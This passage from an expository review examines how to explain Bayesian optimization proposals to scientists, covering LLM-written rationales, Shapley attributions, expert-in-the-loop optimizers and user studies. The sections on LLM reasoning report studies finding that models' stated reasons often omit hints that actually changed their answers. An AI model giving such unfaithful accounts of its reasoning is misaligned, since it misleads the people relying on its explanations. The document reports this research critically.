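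Even if a language model's explanation is true, it may not be the reason for the choice. The chemist can repeat the calculation if a standard optimizer chose the recipe, but there is no formula to check if the language model chose it. The model may have picked the solvent because the name often appears in successful recipes, and its statement about uncertainty could be true by luck, especially if its prompt contained no values of σ.

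### Do the reasons match the choices?

*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested whether experimental results affect a language model's choices. In each of five rounds, the models chose 128 genes to switch off in cells, looking for genes with a strong effect. In some runs, the researchers shuffled the results so that each gene had another gene's measurement. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 effective genes with the true results and 57.6 with the shuffled ones. The differences were also small or inconsistent on four other datasets. If a model in this test had written that it chose a gene because of the data, there would have been good reason to doubt that explanation.

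However, similar totals do not prove that the model chose the same genes. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. They found that language models tend to choose experiments close to those already listed in the prompt. Shuffling the results leaves that list unchanged, so the search may change little even if the model responds to results.

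Akke and colleagues studied five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven datasets from chemistry, biology and materials science. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing each batch. A separate language model read this reasoning and estimated how strongly it favored each option, such as each ligand. These estimates correlated well with the choices (0.76), so stated preferences are a fairly good guide to what a model will pick. The correlation doesn't show that the preferences caused the choice.

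Statements about exploration were much less informative. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning texts. But a stronger stated intention to explore did not go with recipes that were farther from earlier ones, or with rarer settings. It was only weakly related to how many new options the model tried. The researchers tested three remedies:

- An extra sentence in the prompt asking the model to consider the whole search space and reduce uncertainty made no difference.
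- A statistical tool with predictions and uncertainties made the stated intentions match the choices somewhat better.
- Removing the list of past results, so that the model could learn from them only through the tool, improved the match further.

Akke and colleagues conclude that the language models do try to explore but are bad at finding uncertain regions. A chemist who reads that a recipe "explores a new region" is misled whether the model tried and failed or never tried, and should check the predicted uncertainty (σ) or the distance to earlier recipes instead.

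The models also revised their stated beliefs too much in response to new data. A rational forecaster can't predict which way its next revision will go, because it would already have made any change it could foresee. The models' revisions were partly predictable, even after the researchers corrected for errors in measuring the beliefs. A model's rationale may therefore give too much weight to the latest batch of data.

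No setup in this study clearly beat the average of the standard statistical methods across all the datasets, although the models beat the best of those methods on two. Whether language models choose experiments well is not settled, since *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion in its title. But a model that chooses good experiments can still give poor reasons for them.

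### What stated reasoning leaves out

Some of the best evidence about omitted reasons comes from outside experiment selection. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Some prompts contained a hint, such as an answer the user seemed to favor. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

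Across 41,832 runs, the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. It averaged 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. Young also cites earlier rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures depend partly on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

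In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' thinking texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. Final answers are usually shorter, and keywords are a crude measure, but a gap this large suggests that a scientist who reads only the polished rationale can miss an influence that the thinking text mentions. Even the thinking text may not show how a model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a follow-up on this gap, cites work that examined models' internal activity and found that some settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning.

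These percentages do not carry over directly to experiment selection. A multiple-choice question has one correct answer, and the researcher knows which hint was added. A proposed recipe may depend on dozens of results, the task description and general chemical knowledge, and nobody has a complete list of these influences to score the rationale against.

Akke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 chose aromatic amino acids too often when the prompt named the protein TrpB, even though those amino acids gave worse results on average. The name may have had this effect because TrpB is part of an enzyme that makes tryptophan, an aromatic amino acid. A rationale that mentioned only chemical properties would leave out the effect of the name. On direct arylation, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand CgMe-PPh, although EDBO had reached a 100% yield with it.

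BORA's hydrogen example shows why such influences are hard to spot. The experiment card described the photocatalyst as one that "shows good Hydrogen Evolution Rate", and the model later advised in a comment using as much of it as possible. But the best mixture contained 3.40 units of photocatalyst, and two later mixtures with 3.80 did worse, although other ingredients differed too. The comment attributed the advice to the data, but it may instead have come from the card or the model's general knowledge.

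### Writing the reason into the acquisition function

A language model can also turn a scientist's request into code and leave the choice to a standard optimizer. In a session described in *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (2026), the user asked the system to explore, but only among molecules similar to those that had scored at least 10. The language model edited the acquisition function and left the surrogate and the data unchanged. In simplified form, the new score was

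score = μ + κσ + w × similarity to the best molecules

where κ is the weight on uncertainty and w is the weight on similarity. The next five molecules scored 9.8, 8.6, 9.1, 8.2 and 11.1, and the last was a new best. The user then asked for more exploration around that molecule as well, and the language model added it to the reference molecules and raised κ. One of the next five molecules equaled the best score. A single session doesn't show that the method works better than others, but it does show how a request can become something a scientist can inspect.

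Suppose κ and w are both 2. One molecule has μ = 8.5, σ = 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9, so it scores 11.9. Another has μ = 8.6, σ = 1.2 and a similarity of 0.2, so it scores 11.4. Without the similarity term, the second would score higher, with 11.0 against 10.1. The chemist can see that the first molecule ranked higher because of the similarity the user asked for, and since the score is still a sum, ShapleyBO could divide it further. κ and w still need checking because the language model chose them, and a smaller w could have reversed the result.

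## Deciding whether to follow a proposal, and whether explanations improve the decision

Even when the reasons for a proposal are clear, the chemist still has to decide whether to run it. Ignoring an optimizer can lead to worse results. Adachi and colleagues cite a survey in which most AI researchers preferred to tune their models by hand, although an earlier comparison had found manual tuning worse than picking settings at random. Always following the optimizer can also lead to worse results, because the chemist may know something that the surrogate model doesn't capture.

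An explanation should therefore help people tell good proposals from bad ones, and counting correct decisions is not enough to show that it does. Suppose a program makes 20 proposals, 16 of them worth running, and a chemist judges them with and without explanations.

| | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 12 of 16 | 2 of 4 | 14 of 20 |
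| With explanations | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 16 of 20 |

In this invented case, explanations lead to more correct decisions, but only because the chemist now accepts everything. If the next 20 proposals included 10 bad ones, accepting everything would give 10 correct decisions. Without explanations, the chemist would make 12 or 13 correct decisions if they accepted good and bad proposals at the same rates as before. A study can measure whether people spot bad proposals only if it includes some.

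Researchers have tested explained proposals with battery scientists, fusion physicists, simulated exosuit wearers and people cooking virtual eggs.

### Two candidates and a fading preference

CoExBO, the system that Adachi and colleagues tried with battery researchers, assumes that experts find it easier to compare two recipes than to put their knowledge into numbers. Before the campaign, the expert looks at 100 random pairs of recipes and picks the more promising one in each. A second Gaussian process learns from these choices how likely any recipe is to win a comparison. CoExBO then converts this probability into the same units as the surrogate's prediction.

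In each round, the program offers two candidates, one influenced by the expert's preference and one chosen by the ordinary confidence bound. The expert's choice between them also becomes new data for the preference model.

To include the preference, the program takes a weighted average:

combined prediction = (1 − w) × μ + w × preference

w = σ² / (σ² + s² + γt²σ²)

Here s is the uncertainty of the preference model, t is the round number, and γ sets how quickly the preference fades. The preference counts most where the surrogate is uncertain and the expert's choices have been consistent. The last term caps the preference's weight at 1/(1 + γt²), however sure the expert is. Adachi and colleagues used γ = 0.01, and the later fusion study used 0.1.

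| Round | Highest possible weight, γ = 0.01 | Highest possible weight, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 91% |
| 4 | 86% | 38% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |
| 20 | 20% | 2% |
| 40 | 6% | 0.6% |

Suppose the surrogate predicts a yield of 60% for a recipe and the expert's preference corresponds to a yield of 80%, each with a σ of 8. With γ = 0.01, the combined prediction is about 70% in round 1 and 63% in round 20.

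The combination also reduces the uncertainty, from 8 to about 5.7 in round 1, because the program treats the expert's preference as extra evidence. The second candidate therefore gets a smaller exploration bonus wherever the expert has a firm opinion, even a wrong one.

### What the no-harm guarantee covers

As the campaign goes on, the weight on the preference approaches zero and the two candidates become the same, so it no longer matters which one the expert picks. Even if the expert always picked the worse candidate, the campaign would eventually converge as fast as it would with the ordinary confidence bound, a rule that Srinivas and colleagues proved converges. Adachi and colleagues call this a no-harm guarantee.

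The guarantee applies only in the long run, and many laboratory campaigns are short. The Mitsunobu campaign took four rounds, and at that point a preference in CoExBO could still have a weight of up to 86%. Adachi and colleagues acknowledge that early results may be worse than with the ordinary rule. The guarantee also does not protect against a poor surrogate, whose influence grows as the expert's fades.

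Adachi and colleagues also state that accurate preferences provably speed up the search. They compare the two rules by the largest possible gap between a chosen result and the best one, and prove that this limit is smaller when the preferences are accurate. A smaller limit does not guarantee a smaller gap, since limits of 10 and 20 would still allow actual gaps of 8 and 4.

Simulations give more practical evidence. Adachi and colleagues simulated experts of different reliability on a four-parameter test function, including some who deliberately picked the worse candidate. With these hostile experts, CoExBO had done about as well as the ordinary confidence bound after 100 experiments. That is reassuring, although few laboratories can run that many.

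### Four battery researchers

In the trial with real experts, four battery researchers looked for the electrolyte that conducts ions best by varying the lithium salt concentration and two solvent ratios. One task used a well-known mixture. The other replaced one of the usual carbonate solvents with an acetate, which gave a mixture none of the participants knew. The program calculated each result from a curve fitted to published measurements and added some noise, so nobody had to make any electrolytes.

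The researchers did both tasks with and without explanations. With explanations, they picked the better candidate more often and found good electrolytes sooner. They also did better than eight other methods, including manual search and an ordinary optimizer. Their accuracy stayed steady over the 40 experiments, whereas without explanations it varied a lot, especially near the end, when the two candidates were more similar. The explanations added almost no time, because the researchers spent most of each round deliberating.

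These results are promising, but they come from only four people. Adachi and colleagues show the accuracies only in charts and report no significance test. They also don't state whether the participants worked with or without explanations first. If they worked without explanations first, practice could account for some of the improvement.

It is also unclear which part of the explanation helped. Besides the maps and Shapley values, CoExBO gives the expert an estimated probability that they made the right choice after each experiment, for example 76%, and an encouraging message. This feedback on the expert's judgment might have improved accuracy without any Shapley values.

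Over many rounds, the feedback could discourage exploration because it scores each choice only by its result. The laboratory measures only the chosen candidate, so the program estimates the other one's result from the surrogate. It counts the choice as right if the chosen candidate has the higher result. In a published illustration, the program applies this rule even though the expert picked the candidate to explore a more uncertain region. In the earlier yield example, the program would probably mark the choice of recipe B as wrong, even if the expert chose it to learn about an uncertain region.

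One participant relied heavily on the optimizer's suggestions at first, a tendency known as automation bias, while another always trusted their own preferences, even when the surrogate had improved. Adachi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations and accountability reduced automation bias, and CoExBO provides both. But they give no figures for how the first participant's choices changed.

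The fading weight gradually reduces the influence of a stubborn preference, so it helps with the second kind of participant but not with someone who accepts too much. Both candidates come from the program, and the expert can't reject both.

Adachi and colleagues also noticed that the experts tended to expect the surrogate and the explanations to describe the whole scientific process, which neither can do with so few data.

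### Two physicists and a simulated laser

Luna Gutierrez and colleagues adapted CoExBO's approach for their fusion optimizer, HL-MBO, which uses a trained neural network and its own version of expected improvement. They also changed how experts express their preferences. Labeling random pairs from the whole search space is tedious, so the physicists first named ranges they considered promising, and the program drew its pairs from those ranges.

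Two physicists labeled 100 pairs in about an hour. During the optimization, two experts chose between the candidates, with a budget of 10 simulated experiments to match a day's work at a laser facility. To build the data, the researchers ran a physics simulator 50,000 times with different settings for five features of the laser pulse. For the test, they changed some of the simulator's physics to imitate the way real experiments differ from simulations.

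In a test with five random seeds, HL-MBO reached the best energy yield in 4 experiments, while the other methods took 9. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues describe this as a 44% improvement in sample efficiency, but 44% is the share of experiments still needed (4 of 9). If the figure is meant to be the share saved, it should be 56% (5 of 9).

The result doesn't show whether explanations helped, because the researchers didn't test HL-MBO without them. They compared different surrogates and acquisition functions, and varied the accuracy of the labels and the quality of the promising ranges. A version that kept the trained network but used CoExBO's original confidence bound did worse than HL-MBO, which suggests that the new acquisition function contributed to the improvement.

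Luna Gutierrez and colleagues also tested HL-MBO on three machine-learning tasks, a search for superconductors and a search for drug-like molecules. In all five, they replaced the expert with a formula that compared the candidates' true results, with some random error added, and picked the better one without using explanations. HL-MBO still outperformed the alternatives, so it can do well without anyone reading its explanations.

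The simulated experts had an unrealistic advantage, though, because the researchers chose promising ranges that contained the true optimum. With deliberately bad ranges, HL-MBO did worse but still beat CoExBO, and on most tasks it matched a leading method that uses no expert knowledge. Part of HL-MBO's lead over CoExBO therefore probably comes from the trained network.

HL-MBO also has a version of the no-harm guarantee. With γ = 0.1, the physicists' preference has a weight of at most 9% by the tenth experiment, so a bad preference has little influence within a day of shots. But the optimizer then relies on the trained network, which Srinivas and colleagues' proof for Gaussian processes does not cover. If the network has learned the wrong physics from the simulator, reducing the physicists' influence could make the recommendations worse.

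According to Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, the physicists used the attributions to decide whether to accept or override suggested shots. The paper doesn't report how many suggestions they overrode or compare the results of the overrides with those of the rejected suggestions. Repeating the task with the attributions hidden would show whether they made a difference.

### An exosuit and a simulated wearer

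Rodemann and colleagues tested an explicit rule, based on Shapley values, for when to overrule a proposal. Their example is a soft exosuit that supports the wearer's back, with separate settings for how much it assists when lifting and lowering a load. In an earlier study, 15 healthy people had lifted a 2 kg load with different settings and said which they preferred. Rodemann and colleagues used these answers to build a function for each person that estimates how much that person would like any combination of settings.

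The rule divides the lifting setting's share of the predicted result by the lowering setting's share, then compares this ratio with the average ratio for the settings that the wearer would choose. The wearer accepts the proposal if

½ < (ratio for the proposal) / (wearer's average ratio) < 2

Suppose the wearer's average ratio is 1.5. A proposal with shares of 6 for lifting and 5 for lowering has a ratio of 1.2, which is 0.8 times the average, so the wearer accepts it. A proposal with shares of 9 and 2 has a ratio of 4.5, which is three times the average, so the wearer rejects it and tries their own setting.

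The researchers compared this team with four alternatives:

- the optimizer alone
- the wearer alone
- a team in which the wearer stepped in every second round
- a team that applied the same kind of rule to the settings themselves, without Shapley values.

The study simulated 40 campaigns of 10 rounds. For each of the 15 people, the team with the Shapley rule had the best average result, and its lead was significant for 10 of them. The most informative comparison is with the last team on the list, which differs only in that its rule doesn't use Shapley values.

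However, a second optimizer made these decisions in place of a human wearer. It had 90 earlier data points and a multiplier of 200 on uncertainty, ten times that of the main optimizer. It applied the rule exactly and, unlike a person, could not misread a chart or be persuaded by a bad proposal. The results suggest that Shapley values contain useful information about when to overrule a proposal, but they don't show that people would use it well. Theobald (2025), in *Explainable AI Makes Exoskeletons Understandable—and Ready for Everyday Use*, an article from the research center where Rodemann works, describes user studies as the next step.

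A person would also have to deal with cases the rule handles badly. If the lowering share is close to zero, a small error can change the ratio greatly. With shares of 6 and 0.5 the ratio is 12, but with 6 and 1 it is 6. If the shares have opposite signs, the ratio is negative, and a wearer with a positive average ratio would always reject the proposal.

The rule also leaves out the exploration shares, because Rodemann and colleagues wanted to compare the optimizer's estimate of each setting's importance with the wearer's. A wearer who follows the rule may therefore reject a proposal that the optimizer made mainly to explore. The display could show both parts of each share so that the wearer could decide whether the exploration is worth an uncomfortable trial.

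### Cooking eggs with and without explanations

Chakraborty and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 213 people recruited online. Participants used a virtual egg cooker to make a soft-boiled egg, adjusting up to five of six parameters, such as the egg's mass and starting temperature. The optimizer recommended a value for each parameter, but the researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong. Participants had five tries per egg and learned after each one whether the egg was perfect, undercooked or overcooked, and whether it was only slightly off.

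Everyone first cooked three eggs with only the recommended values. They then cooked three different eggs with the recommended values and an explanation, given as a bar chart, a rule or a short text. All three formats presented the output of TNTRules.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 185 of 639 (29%) | 344 of 639 (54%) |
| Understanding of the recommendations (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.92 |
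| Mental demand | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Trust score | 58.6 | 61.2 |

Participants also needed fewer tries with explanations. All the differences in the table were statistically significant, although the rise in trust was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The three formats did not differ significantly in success, trust or mental demand. (The paper also gives average success rates of 32% and 59%. Since everyone cooked three eggs in each part, these should equal the percentages in the table.)

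Participants always cooked the eggs without explanations first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Chakraborty and colleagues used a different egg each time so that nobody could reuse a solution, but participants could still have learned how the sliders affect cooking time. A group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown how much people improve through practice alone. The comparison between formats does not have this problem, because all three groups followed the same order.

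The explanations also contained a large part of the answer, as the text for the ostrich egg shows.

| Parameter | Allowed range | Recommended value | Range in the explanation | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yolk-to-white ratio | 0.4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Egg temperature (°C) | 0 to 35 | 32 | 32 to 34 | 34 |
| Yolk temperature (°C) | 60 to 90 | 63 | 61 to 62 | 62 |

Together, the three ranges cover only about 1 in 3,000 of the allowed combinations. Participants still had to find the right values within them, since the middle of each range did not give a perfect egg. But people given the same ranges as plain instructions might have done just as well. The study therefore shows that the ranges help people tune a machine, which is useful to engineers, but not that understanding the optimizer's reasons helps.

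Participants also didn't have to decide whether to follow a proposal. The button for cooking the egg worked only after they had changed at least one value, so they couldn't accept the recommendation as it stood. A chemist, however, can run a proposed recipe unchanged, and that is usually the easiest option.

Chakraborty and colleagues found no evidence that people relied too much on the explanations. Among successful results, 55.7% of participants tried only values within the suggested ranges, and the rest also tried others. But all the explanations were truthful, as the researchers point out, so staying within the ranges was sensible. Over-reliance means following advice one should have rejected, and the study included no misleading explanations. To test for it, the researchers could have given some participants ranges that excluded the correct values, then counted how many tries they needed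 before trying values outside those ranges.

### How this compares with other studies of explanations

Larger reviews of other kinds of AI advice suggest that explanations usually help much less. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles about classification tasks, in which people choose between given answers, and measured effects in standard deviations.

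| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI advice against unexplained AI advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The second row shows the effect of the explanations alone. An effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice itself. The average effect of explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias and 0.05 in those at low risk.

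The averages reported in the egg study give an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations, roughly ten times Haag's estimate. The narrow ranges and the extra practice could account for much of this difference. Haag excluded studies in which the same people worked with and without explanations, because what they learn in one part can affect the other. The two agree on format. Haag found no significant difference between attributions, examples and counterfactuals (which show how an input would have to change to give a different output).

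A chemist using Bayesian optimization has one advantage over most people in these studies, because the laboratory soon measures the result. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) examined whether such feedback matters by reanalyzing 74 studies collected by Vaccaro and colleagues. In those studies, people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone.

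When people had explanations but never learned the right answers, the team did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both explanations and feedback, the team did better by 0.30, although the interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. This fits the idea that people need to see results before they can learn when to believe an explanation. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

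Feedback in a campaign is also less complete than in these experiments. Someone who sorts images can learn the correct answer after each one. A chemist learns the yield of the recipe they ran but not of the one they rejected, so they may never find out that they overruled a good proposal.

Scientists may also have too few rounds to learn from. People in the 74 studies typically made about 30 decisions, whereas a fusion team may get 10 shots in a day. A poor result doesn't prove that the proposal was bad, since an experiment that is unlikely to succeed, such as recipe B, can still be worth running. To judge the optimizer fairly, the chemist would have to compare many results with their predicted values and uncertainties.

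### When an explanation makes people too trusting

In the egg study, trust rose together with performance, but trust can also rise when the advice is wrong. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites research in which richer explanations increased trust and over-reliance even when they were incorrect, and attributes part of this to how explanations direct people's attention. It also warns that people under time pressure may look mainly for evidence that fits the model's framing of the problem. A chemist who reads that the catalyst is the main reason for a proposal may check the catalyst carefully and overlook an unsafe temperature.

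Written reasons may be the riskiest kind of explanation. According to research cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or consistent. BORA and Reasoning BO produce this kind of text, and some errors in their published examples are easy to miss in fluent prose. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to encourage people who would otherwise ignore good advice without persuading those who already accept too much.

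Other studies found no such harm. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, a study of personnel selection, explanations did not make people rely more on wrong advice, but they did not improve performance either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research with health professionals, describes an experiment that varied whether the advice to clinicians was correct. Explanations improved the clinicians' overall ability to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Some other studies in the review found over-reliance, particularly when the explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

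Reviews of trust find equally inconsistent effects. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explanations, which increased trust and reliance in several studies but in others slowed people down, made the task more demanding or left trust unchanged. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also describes mixed results on whether explanations reduce over-reliance. A rise in trust is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has improved decisions.

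A simple precaution is to have people make their own judgment before they see the advice. This can reduce over-reliance, according to research cited in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*. A chemist could write down a recipe, or at least the expected yield of a few candidates, before opening the program's proposal. CoExBO records the expert's preferences before the campaign, but in each round the expert sees the candidates and the explanations before choosing. Recording an independent choice in each round would also show how often the expert and the optimizer disagreed.

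*Imperfections of XAI* points out that little research has examined the effect of incorrect explanations, even outside Bayesian optimization. Researchers could test this effect with chemists on a reaction for which every yield is known, like the one in Doyle's game. Some chemists would see attributions from the real surrogate, and others would see attributions from a surrogate fitted to shuffled yields. If both groups accepted the same proposals, the attributions would not be helping them tell good proposals from bad ones.

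## Testing whether an explanation is true to the optimizer

A laboratory can test an attribution before showing it to any chemist. Most of the tests need only a computer and a saved copy of the surrogate. They check whether the explanation matches the calculation behind the proposal, and whether that calculation is right about the chemistry.

The simplest fidelity test is to repeat the calculation. With a confidence bound, the chemist can put the saved μ and σ into the formula for the proposal and a few rivals and check that the proposal scores best. The shares should also add up to the right total. If they don't, and more random draws don't remove the error, the program is explaining some other quantity.

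Another test is to shuffle the measured yields among the recipes, refit the surrogate and explain the same recipe again. If the chart hardly changes, it doesn't depend on the results. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) cites earlier research that used randomization this way and found that some explanations of image classifiers depended on neither the model nor the data.

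### When the surrogate is wrong

An attribution can pass both tests and still mislead, because it may faithfully describe a bad prediction. The symptom is that measured results keep missing the predictions, either in the same direction or by more than the stated uncertainty allows. To check, the chemist divides each error by the uncertainty of the measurement:

z = (measured yield − μ) / √(σ² + σₙ²)

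where σₙ is again the standard deviation of the noise. If the surrogate is right, z averages zero and lies between −1 and 1 about 68% of the time. *Graph-Based Bayesian Optimization for Quantum Circuit Architecture Search with Uncertainty Calibrated Surrogates* (2025) uses the same percentage to check its surrogate. Here are six invented proposals, with a noise of 2 percentage points.

| Proposal | μ | σ | Measured yield | z |
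|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 3 | 64 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 66 | 5 | 58 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 74 | 2 | 69 | −1.8 |
| 4 | 62 | 8 | 55 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 71 | 3 | 73 | +0.6 |
| 6 | 73 | 2 | 68 | −1.8 |

Only two of the six values lie between −1 and 1, when about four should. Their average is −1.2, and chance alone would put the average of six experiments outside ±0.8 only about 5% of the time. The surrogate is predicting yields that are too high, so a chart that attributes a high predicted yield to the temperature may be explaining a yield the reaction won't give.

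The chemist has to save each prediction before running the experiment, because the surrogate adjusts to the result afterwards. *Adapting Nonstationary Multi-output Gaussian Processes to Bayesian Optimization* (2026) follows this procedure. Its diagnostics showed that the predicted means were systematically wrong and the uncertainties too small at the points the acquisition function selected. Errors are especially likely there, since a rule that looks for high scores tends to select recipes whose scores are overestimated. A surrogate that predicts random recipes well can therefore still be wrong about the ones it recommends. Nezami and Anahideh also propose comparing how much each experiment was expected to contribute to exploration and exploitation with how much it did contribute.

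Predicting the result of each past experiment from all the others takes less effort, but this test is less independent than it looks because the program has usually estimated the length scale and other settings from all the data, including the result being predicted.

Early in a campaign, the model's uncertainty estimates may be badly wrong. *Active Learning for Calibrating Entangling Gates via Surrogate-Based Optimization* (2026) tested Gaussian processes on a three-parameter problem and found that, with only 10 training points, the stated uncertainty did not cover the actual error at any noise level. An exploration share computed from such a σ can still add up correctly. In *Kernel Model Validation*, Graziani and Ngom (2025) argue that uncertainty estimates have limited value unless someone has checked their calibration, and they describe how poor calibration can slow an optimizer's convergence.

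*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) presents two ways to correct a surrogate's predictive distribution. One keeps the mean and fits a new distribution to the surrogate's past standardized errors. The other guarantees the right coverage on average, but only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Experiments chosen sequentially by an optimizer do not meet this condition. If a laboratory corrects σ, the acquisition function and the explanation must both use the corrected value.

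### An average of what?

A Shapley value compares the proposal with an average, and someone has to choose what to average over. If the predicted yield is the sum of a temperature term and a catalyst term, the Shapley value for temperature is the temperature term at the proposed setting minus its average.

| Temperature (°C) | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature term | 30 | 50 | 70 | 64 | 46 |

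The program proposes 100 °C, where the temperature term is 64. That term averages 52 over the whole search space, so the temperature's share is +12. But it averages 66 over the five recipes the chemist has run so far, four at 80 °C and one at 60 °C, so the share compared with those is −2.

Both numbers are correct. The proposed temperature is much better than one picked at random and slightly worse than the ones the chemist has been using. A chart labeled "effect of temperature" would not show which comparison it makes.

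Even the limits of the search space affect the share. If the chemist also allowed 140 and 160 °C, with terms of 20 and 10, the average would fall to about 41 and the share would rise to about +23, but the prediction for the proposed recipe would not change.

Exploration shares are even more sensitive to this choice. In the yield example, recipe B (σ = 8) had uncertainty shares that added up to −4 when it was compared with the whole search space. If it were compared with the recipes already run, whose average σ might be 2, they would add up to +6. Rodemann and colleagues average over the whole search space, which helps explain why uncertainty counted against the proposals in their tests. The same proposals might well have looked exploratory if they had been compared with past experiments.

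The test is to compute the shares with both averages and check whether any share changes sign. If one does, the chart should be labeled with the average used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these methods, concludes that none is free of assumptions, and proposes a checklist for reporting them.

Choosing the average that users find most convincing would be a mistake. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight definitions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None reliably improved the reviewers' accuracy, but three clearly increased their confidence. The definition closest to ShapleyBO's, which samples evenly from the whole range of each feature, gave the most stable attributions, but reviewers found them less clear than average.

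### Parameters that cannot vary separately

The fractions of a mixture must add up to one, so you can't change one alone. *Unveiling the Glass Veil* (2021) applies Shapley values to the oxides in glass, which are fractions of this kind, and notes that the method assumes features contribute independently.

When the program holds one fraction at its proposed value, it is hard to decide how to set the remaining fractions. To compute marginal Shapley values, the program draws them from the search space without regard to the one held, whereas for conditional Shapley values it draws only combinations that are possible given the one held.

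Suppose a chemist mixes solvents A, B and C, with fractions a, b and c, and the surrogate's prediction is

yield = 40 + 50a

The program proposes 60% A, 40% B and no C, with a predicted yield of 70%. If all mixtures are equally likely, the average prediction is 56.7%, which leaves 13.3 points to divide. Because the fractions add up to one, the same surrogate could also have the form

yield = 90 − 50b − 50c

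Both formulas give the same prediction for every mixture that anyone could make.

| Solvent | Marginal, first formula | Marginal, second formula | Conditional, either formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +13.3 | 0 | +7.8 |
| B | 0 | −3.3 | +0.3 |
| C | 0 | +16.7 | +5.3 |

The marginal values give all the credit to A under one formula and none under the other. They depend on how the surrogate's formula is written, and no experiment could show which version is right. The conditional values are the same for both formulas. They give C some credit because the average fraction of A rises from a third to a half when C is zero.

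*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values show what the model uses, which helps in debugging it. In a linear model, a feature missing from the formula always gets a marginal value of zero, but it can get a nonzero conditional value if it is related to one in the formula (*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, 2023). Conditional values show what each setting reveals about the prediction among realistic recipes. They are harder to estimate than marginal values (*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, 2022), although software such as *shapr* (2025) can compute them.

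Marginal values have another problem in a mixture, because the program must evaluate impossible recipes. It might combine the proposal's 60% A with 50% B and 30% C from a random recipe, which makes 140%. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that this forces a model to extrapolate where it has little or no data. A Gaussian process has a large σ there, so impossible recipes can raise the average σ and make a real proposal look less exploratory than it is.

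This matters for ShapleyBO because Rodemann and colleagues define the average with the conditional formula, but the sampling procedure in the earlier version of their paper builds hybrid recipes and so gives marginal values. The conditional and marginal values agree when every parameter can vary freely, as in the paper's tests on invented functions. For a mixture, the chemist should check whether the program's hybrid recipes add up to 100%, and compute both kinds of value if possible.

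*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, which the program Lean has checked, relies on the existence of equally good models that rank the features differently, as the two formulas do here. A chemist can avoid the problem by asking about a specific exchange. Replacing 10 percentage points of B with A raises the predicted yield by 5 points under either formula.

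### When SHAP and LIME disagree

Luna Gutierrez and colleagues show physicists Shapley values, computed with SHAP, alongside LIME's local straight-line approximations. Both methods explain the acquisition score, the predicted result and the uncertainty. The paper presents the methods' differences as complementary perspectives that help experts identify influential parameters with more confidence.

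A good argument for this view is that the two methods measure different things. SHAP compares a setting with an average, while LIME estimates what a small change would do. In the temperature example, SHAP would give a recipe at the 80 °C peak a share of +18, but LIME's straight line would be almost flat if it were fitted closely around a smooth peak. SHAP would show that the temperature matters, and LIME would show that there is little to gain by adjusting it.

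Such disagreement is almost inevitable with acquisition scores. The optimizer chose the proposal with the best score, so a small change to any setting should lower that score or leave it the same. A sufficiently local LIME will therefore give values near zero, except for settings at the edge of their range or choices such as the solvent. The slopes of μ and σ are more informative because they show the chemist how the optimizer trades predicted yield against uncertainty. If the rule is μ + 2σ and one more degree would raise the predicted yield by 0.4 points, it must also lower σ by about 0.2.

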